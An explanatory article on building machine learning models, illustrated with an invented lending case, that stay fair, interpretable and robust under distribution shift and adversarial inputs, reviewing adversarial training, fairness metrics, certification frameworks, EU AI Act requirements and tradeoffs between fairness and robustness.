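# Building and testing machine learning models that stay fair and interpretable under data shift and adversarial inputs

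## The four demands placed on one model

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past cases and applies to new ones. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. In these settings, people want a model to do more than fit past cases accurately. It should also stay accurate when the population changes, withstand inputs altered to mislead it, and treat groups of people fairly. The people who rely on it should also be able to learn why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have mostly worked on these four demands in separate subfields, so anyone who has to meet them all in one model must first compare the definitions.

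Suppose a lender trains a model on past applications from its home region and then uses it in another region. Each past application consists of features x, such as income, debts and time in the current job, and a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The lender may also know the applicant's protected group z, a group of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is a concern.

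Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model parameters θ that give the smallest average loss on the past cases, a loss being a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write it in essence as

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, ℓ the loss and n the number of past cases. The formula covers those n cases and nothing else. Liu and colleagues trace much of the trouble that follows to spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. Most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background, for instance, so a model that should tell sea turtles from tortoises will probably come to rely on the blue. A lender's equivalent might be the name of the broker who forwarded the application, if one broker happened to serve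 a prosperous town.

### When the population changes

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) sorts shifts by which probability differs between the two. The lending cases below are invented.

| Shift | What differs | Lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of features | The new region has many more seasonal workers, who repay as reliably as seasonal workers with the same file did at home |
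| Label shift | P(Y), the frequency of each label | A large employer closes, and defaults rise from 8% to 15% of loans |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the relation between features and label | At home, renters default more than owners on the same income; in the new region well-paid people rent too, and the difference vanishes |
| Demographic shift | P(Z), the proportions of the groups | Applicants born abroad make up 5% of the total at home and 30% in the new region |

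The survey adds dependence shift, in which the link between group and label changes although the groups keep their proportions.

These shifts rarely occur alone. The overall default rate depends both on who applies and on how likely each kind of applicant is to default, so a lender who sees defaults rise cannot tell from that figure which has changed. A lender can spot covariate shift within weeks by comparing application forms from the two regions. Concept shift stays hidden until enough of the new loans have been repaid or defaulted, and the survey rates it the hardest of the shifts that involve only features and labels.

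A model can also shift its own data. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the example of film recommendations that change viewers' tastes, and therefore the data later collected from them. In lending, applicants whom the model rejects leave no repayment record, so they are missing from the next training set. Because data can change in so many ways, "robust" means little without saying what the model is robust against, and Liu and colleagues insist that studies of robustness specify this.

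### Inputs altered to mislead

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to see. In lending, a broker who roughly knows how the model scores applications might alter the declared income and time in the current job, each by too little for a clerk to query, until the model approves an application it would have refused.

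The symbol ε denotes the largest allowed change to an input. A common convention, the ℓ∞ norm, lets every feature move by up to ε after the features are rescaled to comparable ranges. This suits pixels better than loan files, because an applicant can misstate income much more easily than a date of birth. A lender would therefore want a separate limit for each feature.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's current loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on. With η for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data, the problem is

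min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. (Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to whole populations by minimising the worst average loss over a set of possible data distributions.) Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes as follows.

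1. Draw a batch of past applications with their known outcomes.
2. For each application x, choose a random starting point x⁰ no further than ε from x in any feature.
3. Compute how the loss changes as each feature changes, and move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range.
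5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times. In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ), where Π stands for the projection.
6. Make the outer update: keep the perturbed applications fixed, and change θ so as to lower the loss on them. Then draw the next batch.

Suppose a borrower who defaulted has a rescaled income of 0.50, and let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.04. The search may start at 0.47. The loss on a defaulter grows as the model predicts a lower risk of default, so the search raises income to 0.51, 0.55, 0.59 and then 0.63, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. The outer update trains the model to classify this borrower as a defaulter even at 0.60. With k inner steps, each update takes k + 1 gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

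A low value of the true inner maximum in the min-max formula would rule out every attack within ε, but PGD finds only a high point of the loss and cannot prove that no higher one exists. To investigate this gap, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found many distinct peaks, all with very similar loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. In 2017 their best networks kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify clean images.

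### Fairness between groups, and another thing with the same name

Most fairness measures in this literature compare rates between protected groups. In the following example of 300 invented loan applicants, a positive prediction is an approved loan, and a truly positive case is an applicant who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 160 | 60 |
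| Would repay, and approved | 144 | 45 |
| Would default | 40 | 40 |
| Would default, but approved | 8 | 8 |
| All approved | 152 | 53 |

Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same approval rate. Here the rates are 152/200, or 76%, and 53/100, or 53%, so the gap is 23 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among applicants who would repay. Those rates are 144/160, or 90%, and 45/60, or 75%, a gap of 15 points. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default. In the table these are 20% in both groups, so the lender violates equalised odds only because its approval rates differ among those who would repay.

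A designer who will tolerate some unfairness sets a fairness allowance, written τ. If τ is an equal opportunity gap of 10 percentage points, this model fails. The lender could close the gap by approving 54 more good applicants in group B, or by turning away 24 more in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down, and the gap alone does not reveal it. A useful second figure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. The model classifies 88% of group A and 77% of group B correctly, so its worst-group accuracy is 77%, and turning away good applicants in group A would not raise it.

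If the lender takes the better course and approves 54 of the 60, equalised odds holds exactly. The demographic parity gap is still 14 points because a larger share of group A would repay. Suppose the model is then used in a region where only 40% of group B would repay, and the approval rates for applicants who would repay and those who would not stay the same. Group B's overall approval rate drops from 62% to 48% and the demographic parity gap doubles to 28 points, even though the model is unchanged. A fairness figure therefore depends on both the model and the population. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate several of the numbers in such a table.

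Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires similar treatment for similar people. The survey of fairness under shift states it as a bound, in which K is a constant:

d( f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ) ) ≤ K · D( xᵢ, xⱼ )

D measures how different two applicants are and d how different their outcomes are. The condition resembles adversarial robustness because both limit how far a small change in the input can move the output. But the protection it gives depends on how D is defined. If D places two postcodes far apart, the bound lets a lender treat otherwise identical neighbours quite differently. The survey also lists counterfactual fairness, which uses a causal model to test whether a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group.

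Papers on adversarial training often use "fairness" to refer to the class-wise robustness gap, which is the difference in accuracy under attack between output classes, such as "cat" and "car", rather than between protected groups. The lender's model has two output classes, "repays" and "defaults". If it still recognised 80% of repayers under attack but only 50% of defaulters, the class-wise gap would be 30 percentage points, even if the figures were identical for men and women. A method that narrows the gap between classes may leave the gap between protected groups unchanged, and vice versa. Readers cannot tell from the word "fair" in a paper's title which gap its experiments measured.

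### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models are readable by design. If a scorecard adds 20 points for a permanent job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, anyone can see how it reached a score, and a logistic regression with a handful of features is almost as easy to read. A large neural network can't be read this way, so its users turn to post hoc explanations, which are computed after training and usually assign each input feature a weight for a given prediction.

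An explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation's feature weights match the features' real effects on the prediction. Suppose an explanation gives income as the main reason for refusing a loan. If replacing the applicant's income with an average one barely changes the score, while changing the postcode changes it a great deal, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to a loan officer. This test is imperfect, because changing a single value can produce an applicant unlike any real one.

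An interpretable model is not necessarily fair. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression that excluded sensitive attributes still had an equal opportunity gap of 16.5 percentage points against a marginalised subgroup, whose rate of favourable outcomes was about two thirds of the comparison group's. A neural network ranked borrowers more accurately but lowered that ratio to 0.58. Excluding the sensitive attributes was not enough, presumably because other features carry much of the same information. The interpretable model does offer a chance to see which features those are.

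### Why the demands arrive together

Official frameworks ask for all of this at once. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable, which includes robustness to new conditions
- safe
- secure and resilient, which includes resistance to adversarial examples
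- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST warns that working on the characteristics of trustworthy AI one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because they usually trade off against each other. It leaves people to judge how to balance them in each context. The 2023 version is still current, but a revision is in progress.

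The European Union's AI Act makes similar demands legally binding for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against it. The data must also reflect the geographical setting in which the system will work, a requirement that directly affects a lender moving between regions. Under Article 13, on transparency, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must be able to interpret its output, and the instructions must cover its performance for specific groups where appropriate. Article 15 covers robustness and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Nolte and colleagues match that article's "robustness" to distribution shift and its "cybersecurity" to deliberate attack. They also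 point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most of the research concerns models.

None of these articles contains a number. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and Article 10 does not specify whether to use demographic parity or equal opportunity. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only finished standard for high-risk systems was one on quality management. For now, a lender has to choose its own ε, fairness measure and τ, and defend those choices.

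The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone its high-risk requirements and gives the delay in standards as one reason. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a, which already applies, lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and if no other data would do. Without such data, a lender often cannot calculate a gap between groups.

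IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reported in November that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, was urging lenders to test for bias now, since retraining a model would take months of the year remaining before the deadline. If a private lender's model is in service before the deadline, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The lender in the example would want to settle early with its lawyers whether retraining for a second region counts as a significant change.

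## Stating the demands as one mathematical problem

A lender that has chosen an ε, a fairness measure and a τ still has separate requirements, each with its own formula. Several researchers have tried to merge such requirements into one mathematical problem, usually by choosing a set of changes that the model might face and requiring it to behave well under the worst one. Adversarial training already does this for attacks. Its set contains every input within ε of the original, and it controls the worst loss over that set. To cover new populations as well, the set has to contain whole distributions of cases.

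With 𝒰 for the set and Q for a distribution in it, the combined problem is

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒰 of [ average loss under Q ]

subject to: max over Q in 𝒰 of [ gap between groups under Q ] ≤ τ

Without the constraint, the top line is distributionally robust optimisation. The constraint adds fairness, with τ measured in percentage points of the gap the designer chooses. The usefulness of the formulation depends mostly on 𝒰. A small set may leave out the change that actually happens, while a large one may contain populations so unfavourable that no useful model meets the constraint.

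The loss has to stay in the problem, because robustness and fairness are easy to achieve without it. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) made this point about robustness in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, an earlier framework with no fairness term. They describe changes by assigning each input a probability distribution over altered versions of it, and define robustness at that input as the probability that an altered version gets the same prediction. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is therefore perfectly robust. Robustness becomes valuable when combined with accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of cases, and the changes alter the true label in at most 1% of cases and the prediction in 5%, it is right on at least 84% of the altered cases.

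Fairness can be satisfied in the same way. A lender that approves every applicant satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds in any population, and its decisions are easy to explain, but losses from defaults would bankrupt it. A proof that some fair and robust model exists therefore means little unless we also know how accurate that model is.

### Group unfairness over a ball of populations

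Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, take as their set every population within a given distance of the observed data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of earth and measures the cheapest way to reshape one heap into another. Let u be a complete case, with its features, group and label, and let c(u, u′) be the cost of turning case u into case u′. Then

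W_q(P, Q) = ( min over M of E[ c(u, u′)^q ] )^(1/q)

where M is a plan for moving probability from P to Q, and E is the average over the moves in that plan. The exponent q determines how heavily long moves count. Suppose every applicant has a rescaled income of 0.50, and one in ten then moves to 0.70. The distance between the old and new populations is 0.02 for q = 1 and about 0.06 for q = 2. As q grows it approaches 0.20, the longest single move.

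The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution Q with W_q(P, Q) ≤ δ. Other popular distance measures compare only the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. They don't reflect how close an income of 0.51 is to one of 0.50, and they can fail when the new population contains values that the old one lacked.

The ball contains infinitely many populations, so nobody can check them one by one. A duality formula makes the search manageable. For any quantity ψ that depends on a case, such as its loss, and for finite q of at least 1,

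max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ ψ(u) ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ^q + E_P[ max over u′ of ( ψ(u′) − λ c(u, u′)^q ) ] }

The number λ sets the penalty for movement. For each observed case, one finds the altered version that is worst after accounting for this penalty, then adjusts λ to make the total as small as possible. This replaces the search over populations with a search over one number, plus a separate small search for each case.

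For q = ∞ the right-hand side is simpler:

E_P[ max over u′ with c(u, u′) ≤ δ of ψ(u′) ]

Each case may now move by up to δ, however far the others move. If ψ is the loss, c is the largest change in any feature, labels cannot change, and δ = ε, the expression is exactly the average worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. Pointwise attack and population shift are therefore two settings of the same formula. A finite q limits only an average of the movement, so in the worst-case population most applicants may be unchanged while a few have moved a long way.

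To apply this to fairness, Ehyaei and colleagues require the gap between groups to stay within an allowance τ (ε in their notation) everywhere in the ball. For a yes-or-no classifier and q = ∞, the worst gap can be found by counting people near the approval boundary. In the invented example of 300 applicants, the lender approves 144 of the 160 in group A who would repay and 45 of the 60 in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 15 percentage points. Suppose that 4 of the refused applicants in A and 6 of the approved ones in B lie within δ of the boundary. In the worst population, all ten cross it. The rates become 148/160 (92.5%) and 39/60 (65%), and the gap grows to 27.5 points.

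For finite q, all applicants share one budget for movement, and an auditor can work out which use of it widens the gap most. The auditor measures each applicant's distance to the boundary and keeps only those whose crossing would widen the gap. Each crossing uses an amount of the budget equal to the distance raised to the power q, and it widens the gap more if the applicant's group is small. The auditor ranks applicants by how much their crossing widens the gap per unit of budget, then moves them across in that order until the budget runs out. A second pass with the groups swapped covers gaps in the other direction. The ranking is quick even for large datasets, but finding the distances is harder and takes a numerical search for a neural network.

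Small groups make certification difficult. In the example, six people in B moved the gap by 10 points, and four in A moved it by 2.5. Ehyaei and colleagues give a simplified bound that divides the share of all people near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the total, then adds the result to the present demographic parity gap. If 5% of applicants are near the boundary and the smaller group makes up 20% of the total, the bound adds 25 points. If the group makes up 5%, the bound adds 100 points and is uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 100 points anyway.

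Ehyaei and colleagues tested how much measured group gaps depend on which people are sampled, using eight datasets that included US census incomes and home equity credit applications. In one procedure, they drew 1,000 people, trained a classifier and measured its gaps, and repeated this 10,000 times. In another, they trained once and redrew only the 1,000 people on whom they measured the gaps. The gaps varied widely under both procedures, and home equity credit was among the unstable cases. By ordinary sampling theory, if a fixed model has true approval rates of 76% and 53% and is measured on 500 people from each group, the measured gap will lie within about 6 points of the true 23 in 95% of samples. A lender with a τ of 25 points could therefore pass or fail by chance.

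They then tested the worst-case figure on the home equity data. In each of 10,000 runs, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on 1,000 people and computed the worst gap in a ball with δ = 0.01 and q = 2. This figure usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset, as a safe estimate should. The appendix lists δ = 0.001 and 1,000 runs instead, so the correct settings are unclear.

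Every sample in these tests came from the same dataset, so none of the tests involved a new population. They showed only protection against unlucky samples, which an ordinary confidence interval also provides. The main theorem also covers only the population that the sample came from. It shows that, with enough data, the worst gap in the ball around the sample will very probably be at least as large as the gap in that population. For a second region, the lender must assume that the new population lies inside the ball and choose δ before seeing any repayments there.

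The ball also excludes some common shifts. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing anyone's group or label, because they treat those records as trustworthy. Applicants' features can change, but every population in the ball must therefore have the same proportion of each group and, within each group, the same proportion of each label. For example, the ball excludes any change in the share of applicants who belong to group B, or in the share of group B that would repay.

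The paper states the full training problem, with worst loss as the objective and worst gap as the constraint, but its experiments cover only the audit. It also proves that a non-constant classifier meeting the constraint always exists. Like the bankrupt lender, the classifier built in that proof meets the constraint by giving a positive answer to practically everyone in the ball, and it gives a negative one only to cases far from the data.

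### Fairness as stability when groups change size

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, vary something that the ball holds fixed. They keep the people within each group as they are and change only the proportion π of the population that belongs to one group. A classifier is fair, on their definition, if its overall behaviour stays stable as π changes. (With a different set of changes, in which individuals move slightly, the same definition yields individual fairness.)

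In their main example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The positive rate in the whole population is then

Φ(π) = 0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π

The rate is 76% if group 1 makes up a tenth of the population and 60% if it makes up half. The line has a slope of −0.4, and the size of that slope is the demographic parity gap. The equal opportunity gap is the size of the slope when π changes only among truly positive cases. For the lender with true positive rates of 90% and 75%, the line is 0.90 − 0.15π, where π is group B's share of the applicants who would repay.

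So far this restates familiar measures, as Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge. The gap itself never moves, because 80% and 40% stay the same whatever the value of π. Their addition is a target level t for the positive rate. They draw π at random from a chosen range and limit the average squared distance between Φ(π) and t, which splits into two parts:

E[ (Φ(π) − t)² ] = slope² · Var(π) + ( E[Φ(π)] − t )²

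In the example, suppose π is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and t is 0.7. The unfairness part is 0.16/12, or about 0.013. The average rate is 0.6, so the part for missing the target is 0.01. An ordinary parity constraint controls only the slope, so a flat line at the wrong height would satisfy it.

To train a classifier under this limit, Taturyan and colleagues combine many simple ones.

1. Draw 30 values of π.
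2. For each value, train a logistic regression on the same data, weighted to imitate that proportion. If group 1 makes up 20% of the data and π is 50%, each of its members counts 2.5 times and everyone else 0.625 times.
3. Add two constant predictors, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. In most of the experiments, also add 20 models trained on data with some labels flipped, to provide a wider range of slopes.
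4. Compute the positive rate of every predictor at 60 further values of π.
5. Find the mixture of predictors with the lowest average loss whose squared distance from t stays within a budget. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.
6. Score new people with the weighted average of the predictors. This step does not require anyone's group.

The constant predictors ensure that a solution exists, since mixing yes and no in the right proportions gives everyone the score t. On census data with a demographic parity limit, the method relied so heavily on the constant predictors that accuracy collapsed, until the models with flipped labels provided a better way to flatten the line.

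Taturyan and colleagues argue that a general ball of populations could not give as tight a guarantee. They consider a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same cases. If a group makes up 20% of the training data, a ball that covers every proportion from 10% to 90% needs a radius of 1.15. A ball that large also includes a population made up solely of any one third of the training cases, such as the third on which the model does worst. The worst case would then reflect poor performance that has nothing to do with group sizes. Their own set avoids this problem because it is a single line of populations, but it offers no protection against populations off that line.

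In the most demanding test, they trained models on data from 80,000 Californians to predict whether a person's income is high, then applied the models to 11 other US states where White residents make up 68% to 95% of the population. The table gives the results under demographic parity. STABLE is their method, constrained training adds a parity limit to standard training, post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs, and Shifty is an earlier method with guarantees under demographic shift. The last column gives the steepness of the line fitted through the states, in points per 100-point change in the share of White residents.

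| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Furthest from target in any state (points) | Steepness across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Constrained training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 | 4.2 |

STABLE stayed closest to the target and lost no accuracy. Shifty almost closed the gap, but its low accuracy and its distance from the target suggest that its model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

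The last column fits the theory poorly. In the theory, the steepness of the line equals the parity gap, but across real states, standard training had a gap of 12.2 points and a steepness of only 4.1, while post-processing had a gap of 4.0 and a steepness of 21.7. States differ in wages, schooling and many other ways besides racial composition, and these differences can outweigh the effect of group sizes. Taturyan and colleagues note that the shift between states does not exactly follow their model. If only composition changed, the theory would limit STABLE's gap to 1 point at the budget they used, ignoring sampling error, but the measured gap was 5.2 points.

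The other experiments used the Adult dataset of census incomes and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and simulated the shift by reweighting the test data. The shift therefore matched the theory's assumption exactly, and STABLE stayed nearest the target in every setting. On COMPAS, it also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than constrained training and post-processing, but on Adult it gave up more accuracy than they did to reach a low parity gap.

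Measuring distance from the target t also favours STABLE, because the other methods are not designed to reach t. Whether a designer should aim for t depends on the use. If applicants in a new region really are less likely to repay, a lender has little reason to want the approval rate it had in its original region.

### One number for every bias

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes a bolder claim: that unfairness, reliance on spurious features, class imbalance and some distribution shifts are, under certain conditions, the same problem in different units. If so, a team could take a method developed for one of them and apply it to another. The proposed common measure is the conditional mutual information

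I(Ŷ; A | Y)

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true label and A an attribute, which may be a protected group, a spurious feature or the source of the data. It measures how much the attribute reveals about the prediction to someone who already knows the true label. It is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. For the lender with the 15-point equal opportunity gap it is about 0.018 bits, on a scale where a fair coin toss carries one bit.

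The main theorem compares one model's performance on two problems with the same feature space. If the measure is nearly equal on both, and the features of each class overlap enough, worst-group accuracy should be nearly equal too. The permitted difference in accuracy is proportional to the square root of the difference in the measure, divided by the overlap.

A simple case contradicts this. A lending model approves half the applicants in each of two regions with the same mix of applicants. In the first region, everyone it approves would repay and everyone it refuses would default. In the second, every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their features. Sex is unrelated to everything else in both regions. The measure is then zero in each region, and each class's features overlap by 0.5 between the regions, well above the 0.2 that Mehta gives as the usual minimum. By the theorem,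 worst-group accuracy should be the same in both regions, but it is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. The measure captures only errors that fall unequally on the groups, and the errors in the second region affect all groups equally.

The proof goes wrong in its first step, with Fano's inequality. This result from information theory puts a floor under error: if the prediction leaves a lot of uncertainty about the label, the error rate cannot be very low. Mehta uses it as a ceiling:

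worst-group error ≤ ( H(Y|A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) ) / log 2

H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label for someone who knows the attribute. Fano's inequality does not give an upper bound on the error rate. Even if it did, the bound would often be uninformative. When half of each group would repay, H(Y|A) equals log 2, so the upper bound would be at least 100%.

Mehta also offers a formula for converting a spurious correlation into an imbalance between groups. The strength of the correlation is α = P(A=1|Y=1) − P(A=1|Y=0), and the equivalent ratio is

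r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) · P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)

Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of water birds and land birds, and 95% of the water birds and 5% of the land birds appear over water. Then α is 0.90, and the formula gives an r of 19. This follows directly from the definition of r, the number of water birds over water divided by the number of land birds over water, because 95 divided by 5 is 19. The formula describes the same photographs in two ways. It doesn't include a model's behaviour, so only experiments could show that a different dataset with a 19:1 imbalance would do equal harm. The formula also relies on the two percentages adding up to 100. If they were 50 and 10, it would give 2.3, while the true ratio is 5.

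The experiments are inconclusive. Mehta compared six pairs of datasets and counted a pair as agreeing if worst-group accuracies were within 3 points of each other. The differences ranged from 1.9 to 5.8 points, and three of them (3.7, 5.1 and 5.8) exceeded that limit, yet Mehta reported all six pairs as agreeing.

The predicted differences are within about half a point of the observed ones, but the theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot produce a figure such as 2.8 points without further calibration. The predictions also rise almost in proportion to the difference in the measure, at roughly 23 points of accuracy per unit, whereas the theorem uses a square root.

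Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For the pair CelebA (face photographs) and CivilComments (online comments), the paper reports a difference of 5.1 points, but the two datasets are between 10 and 12 points apart in its baseline results under every training method listed. Another test matches a correlation of α = 0.95 with an imbalance of 10:1, but the formula gives 39:1 when classes are balanced.

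The transfer tests are even harder to interpret. Mehta reports that models trained on one dataset and applied directly to an "equivalent" one lose at most 2.6 points of worst-group accuracy compared with training afresh. One of these transfers is from CelebA, a set of face photographs, to Adult, a table of census data. The theorem assumes a single feature space, but a network built for images cannot process tabular data without some conversion, which the paper does not describe. These results give a lender no good reason to expect that a repair for one kind of bias will work on another. The measure is still useful as a check on equalised odds.

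### What the frameworks leave out

The three frameworks cover different changes, and they control different quantities.

| Framework | What may change | What stays fixed | What it controls or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehyaei and colleagues | Features of people within each group and label | Proportions of groups and labels | Worst gap between groups |
| Taturyan and colleagues | Proportions of groups | People within each group, or within each group and label | Drift of a positive rate away from a target |
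| Mehta | Nothing, since it measures one population at a time | | Dependence of predictions on an attribute, given the label |

The sets in Ehyaei et al. and Taturyan et al. share only the original population. A model certified under both could still fail when features and group sizes change together, as they would in most new regions.

None of the three covers the move in the lending example to a region where a smaller share of group B would repay, which doubled the demographic parity gap of a model that satisfied equalised odds. The Wasserstein ball excludes this region because the proportion of repayers in group B has changed. The stability framework also excludes it, because for demographic parity it assumes that each group keeps the same people. The mutual information is zero before and after the move, because the parity gap comes entirely from the difference in repayment between the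 groups.

A designer could widen the ball by assigning a finite distance to a change in a person's group or label. The certificate would then cover such regions, but the worst gap would grow, and the designer would have to decide how many points of rescaled income a changed label counts as. Attacks also need their own set. A broker can alter the declared income on one application but cannot change how many people in a region repay their loans, so a single δ for both attacks and data shift would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

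None of the frameworks has a term for explanations. Some researchers build explanations by worst-case optimisation, but they treat this as a separate problem from the model's accuracy and fairness. Joint training can even make a model harder to read. STABLE starts from logistic regressions, which are fairly easy to interpret one at a time, but its final score may average up to 50 of them and two constants. A lender that needs a readable scorecard would have to impose that condition separately, by restricting the optimisation to scorecards.

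## Checking whether the demands conflict

A designer who writes several demands into one problem still has to find out how much meeting each one will compromise the others. Researchers have shown mathematically that fairness can make a model easier to attack, and that training against attacks can make a model less reliable in a new population. Both results come from very simple models and rest on assumptions that a designer can check.

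### Fairness against resistance to attack

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines fairness as accuracy parity, which requires every group's error rate to be close to the overall error rate. The proof concerns a problem with one feature, x, and two equally common classes, which are also the protected groups. In class −1, x is normally distributed with mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1. In class 1, it is normally distributed with mean μ₊ and a larger standard deviation, K. The model predicts class 1 whenever x exceeds a threshold θ, which is its only parameter.

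Each aim has its own best threshold. With d for the distance μ₊ − μ₋, they are

fair: θ = μ₋ + d / (K + 1)

natural: θ = μ₋ + [ −d + K √( 2(K² − 1) ln K + d² ) ] / (K² − 1)

robust: θ = μ₋ + [ −d + (K² + 1)ε + K √( 2(K² − 1) ln K + (d − 2ε)² ) ] / (K² − 1)

The natural model makes the fewest errors on unaltered cases, which is the goal of standard training. The fair model gives both classes the same error rate. The robust model makes the fewest errors under attack. A case counts as an error under attack if any change to x of up to ε leads to a wrong answer. Tran and colleagues prove that the fair model has the lowest threshold and the robust model the highest, provided K is not too large.

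This example uses μ₋ = −1, μ₊ = 1, K = 5 and ε = 0.1. The table adds a partly fair model, which minimises the overall error plus a quarter of the gap between the two error rates.

| Model | Threshold | Errors in class −1 | Errors in class 1 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.67 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 39.2% |
| Partly fair | 0.03 | 15.2% | 42.3% | 30.4% |
| Natural | 0.79 | 3.6% | 48.4% | 26.8% |
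| Robust | 0.89 | 2.9% | 49.2% | 26.8% |

Under attack, the fair model's error is 12 percentage points higher than the natural model's. Most of this gap exists before the attack, because the fair model gets 36.9% of unaltered cases wrong, compared with 26.0% for the natural model. The attack adds 2.3 points to the fair model's error and 0.8 to the natural model's.

The attack harms the fair model more because its decision boundary lies where class −1 is denser. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can flip a correct answer only if x is within 0.1 of the boundary. A boundary at 0.79 passes through the tail of class −1, where few cases are that close. To equalise the error rates, the fair model moves the boundary to −0.67, near the centre of that class, where its members are almost five times as dense.

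Tran and colleagues express this as the average distance between a case and the boundary. They prove that no threshold between the two class means has a smaller average distance than the fair one. In the example, the average is 2.53 for the fair model, 2.91 for the natural one and 2.95 for the robust one. The average is only a rough guide to vulnerability, since it includes cases the model already gets wrong and cases too far away for the attacker to reach.

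The fair model also achieves fairness mostly by levelling down, raising the error rate of class −1 by 33 points while lowering that of class 1 by less than 12. The partly fair model is a better compromise because it narrows the gap from 45 points to 27 while raising the error under attack by only 3.5 points. Closing the remaining 27 points raises that error by almost 9 more. A fairness allowance τ well above zero can therefore avoid most of the conflict.

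The theorem's most important assumption is that groups and classes coincide. For the lender, this would mean treating repayers and defaulters as the two protected groups and equalising error rates between them. The proof does not cover men and women, since each group contains both repayers and defaulters. Equal opportunity can't be defined in the example, because only one of the groups has any truly positive cases.

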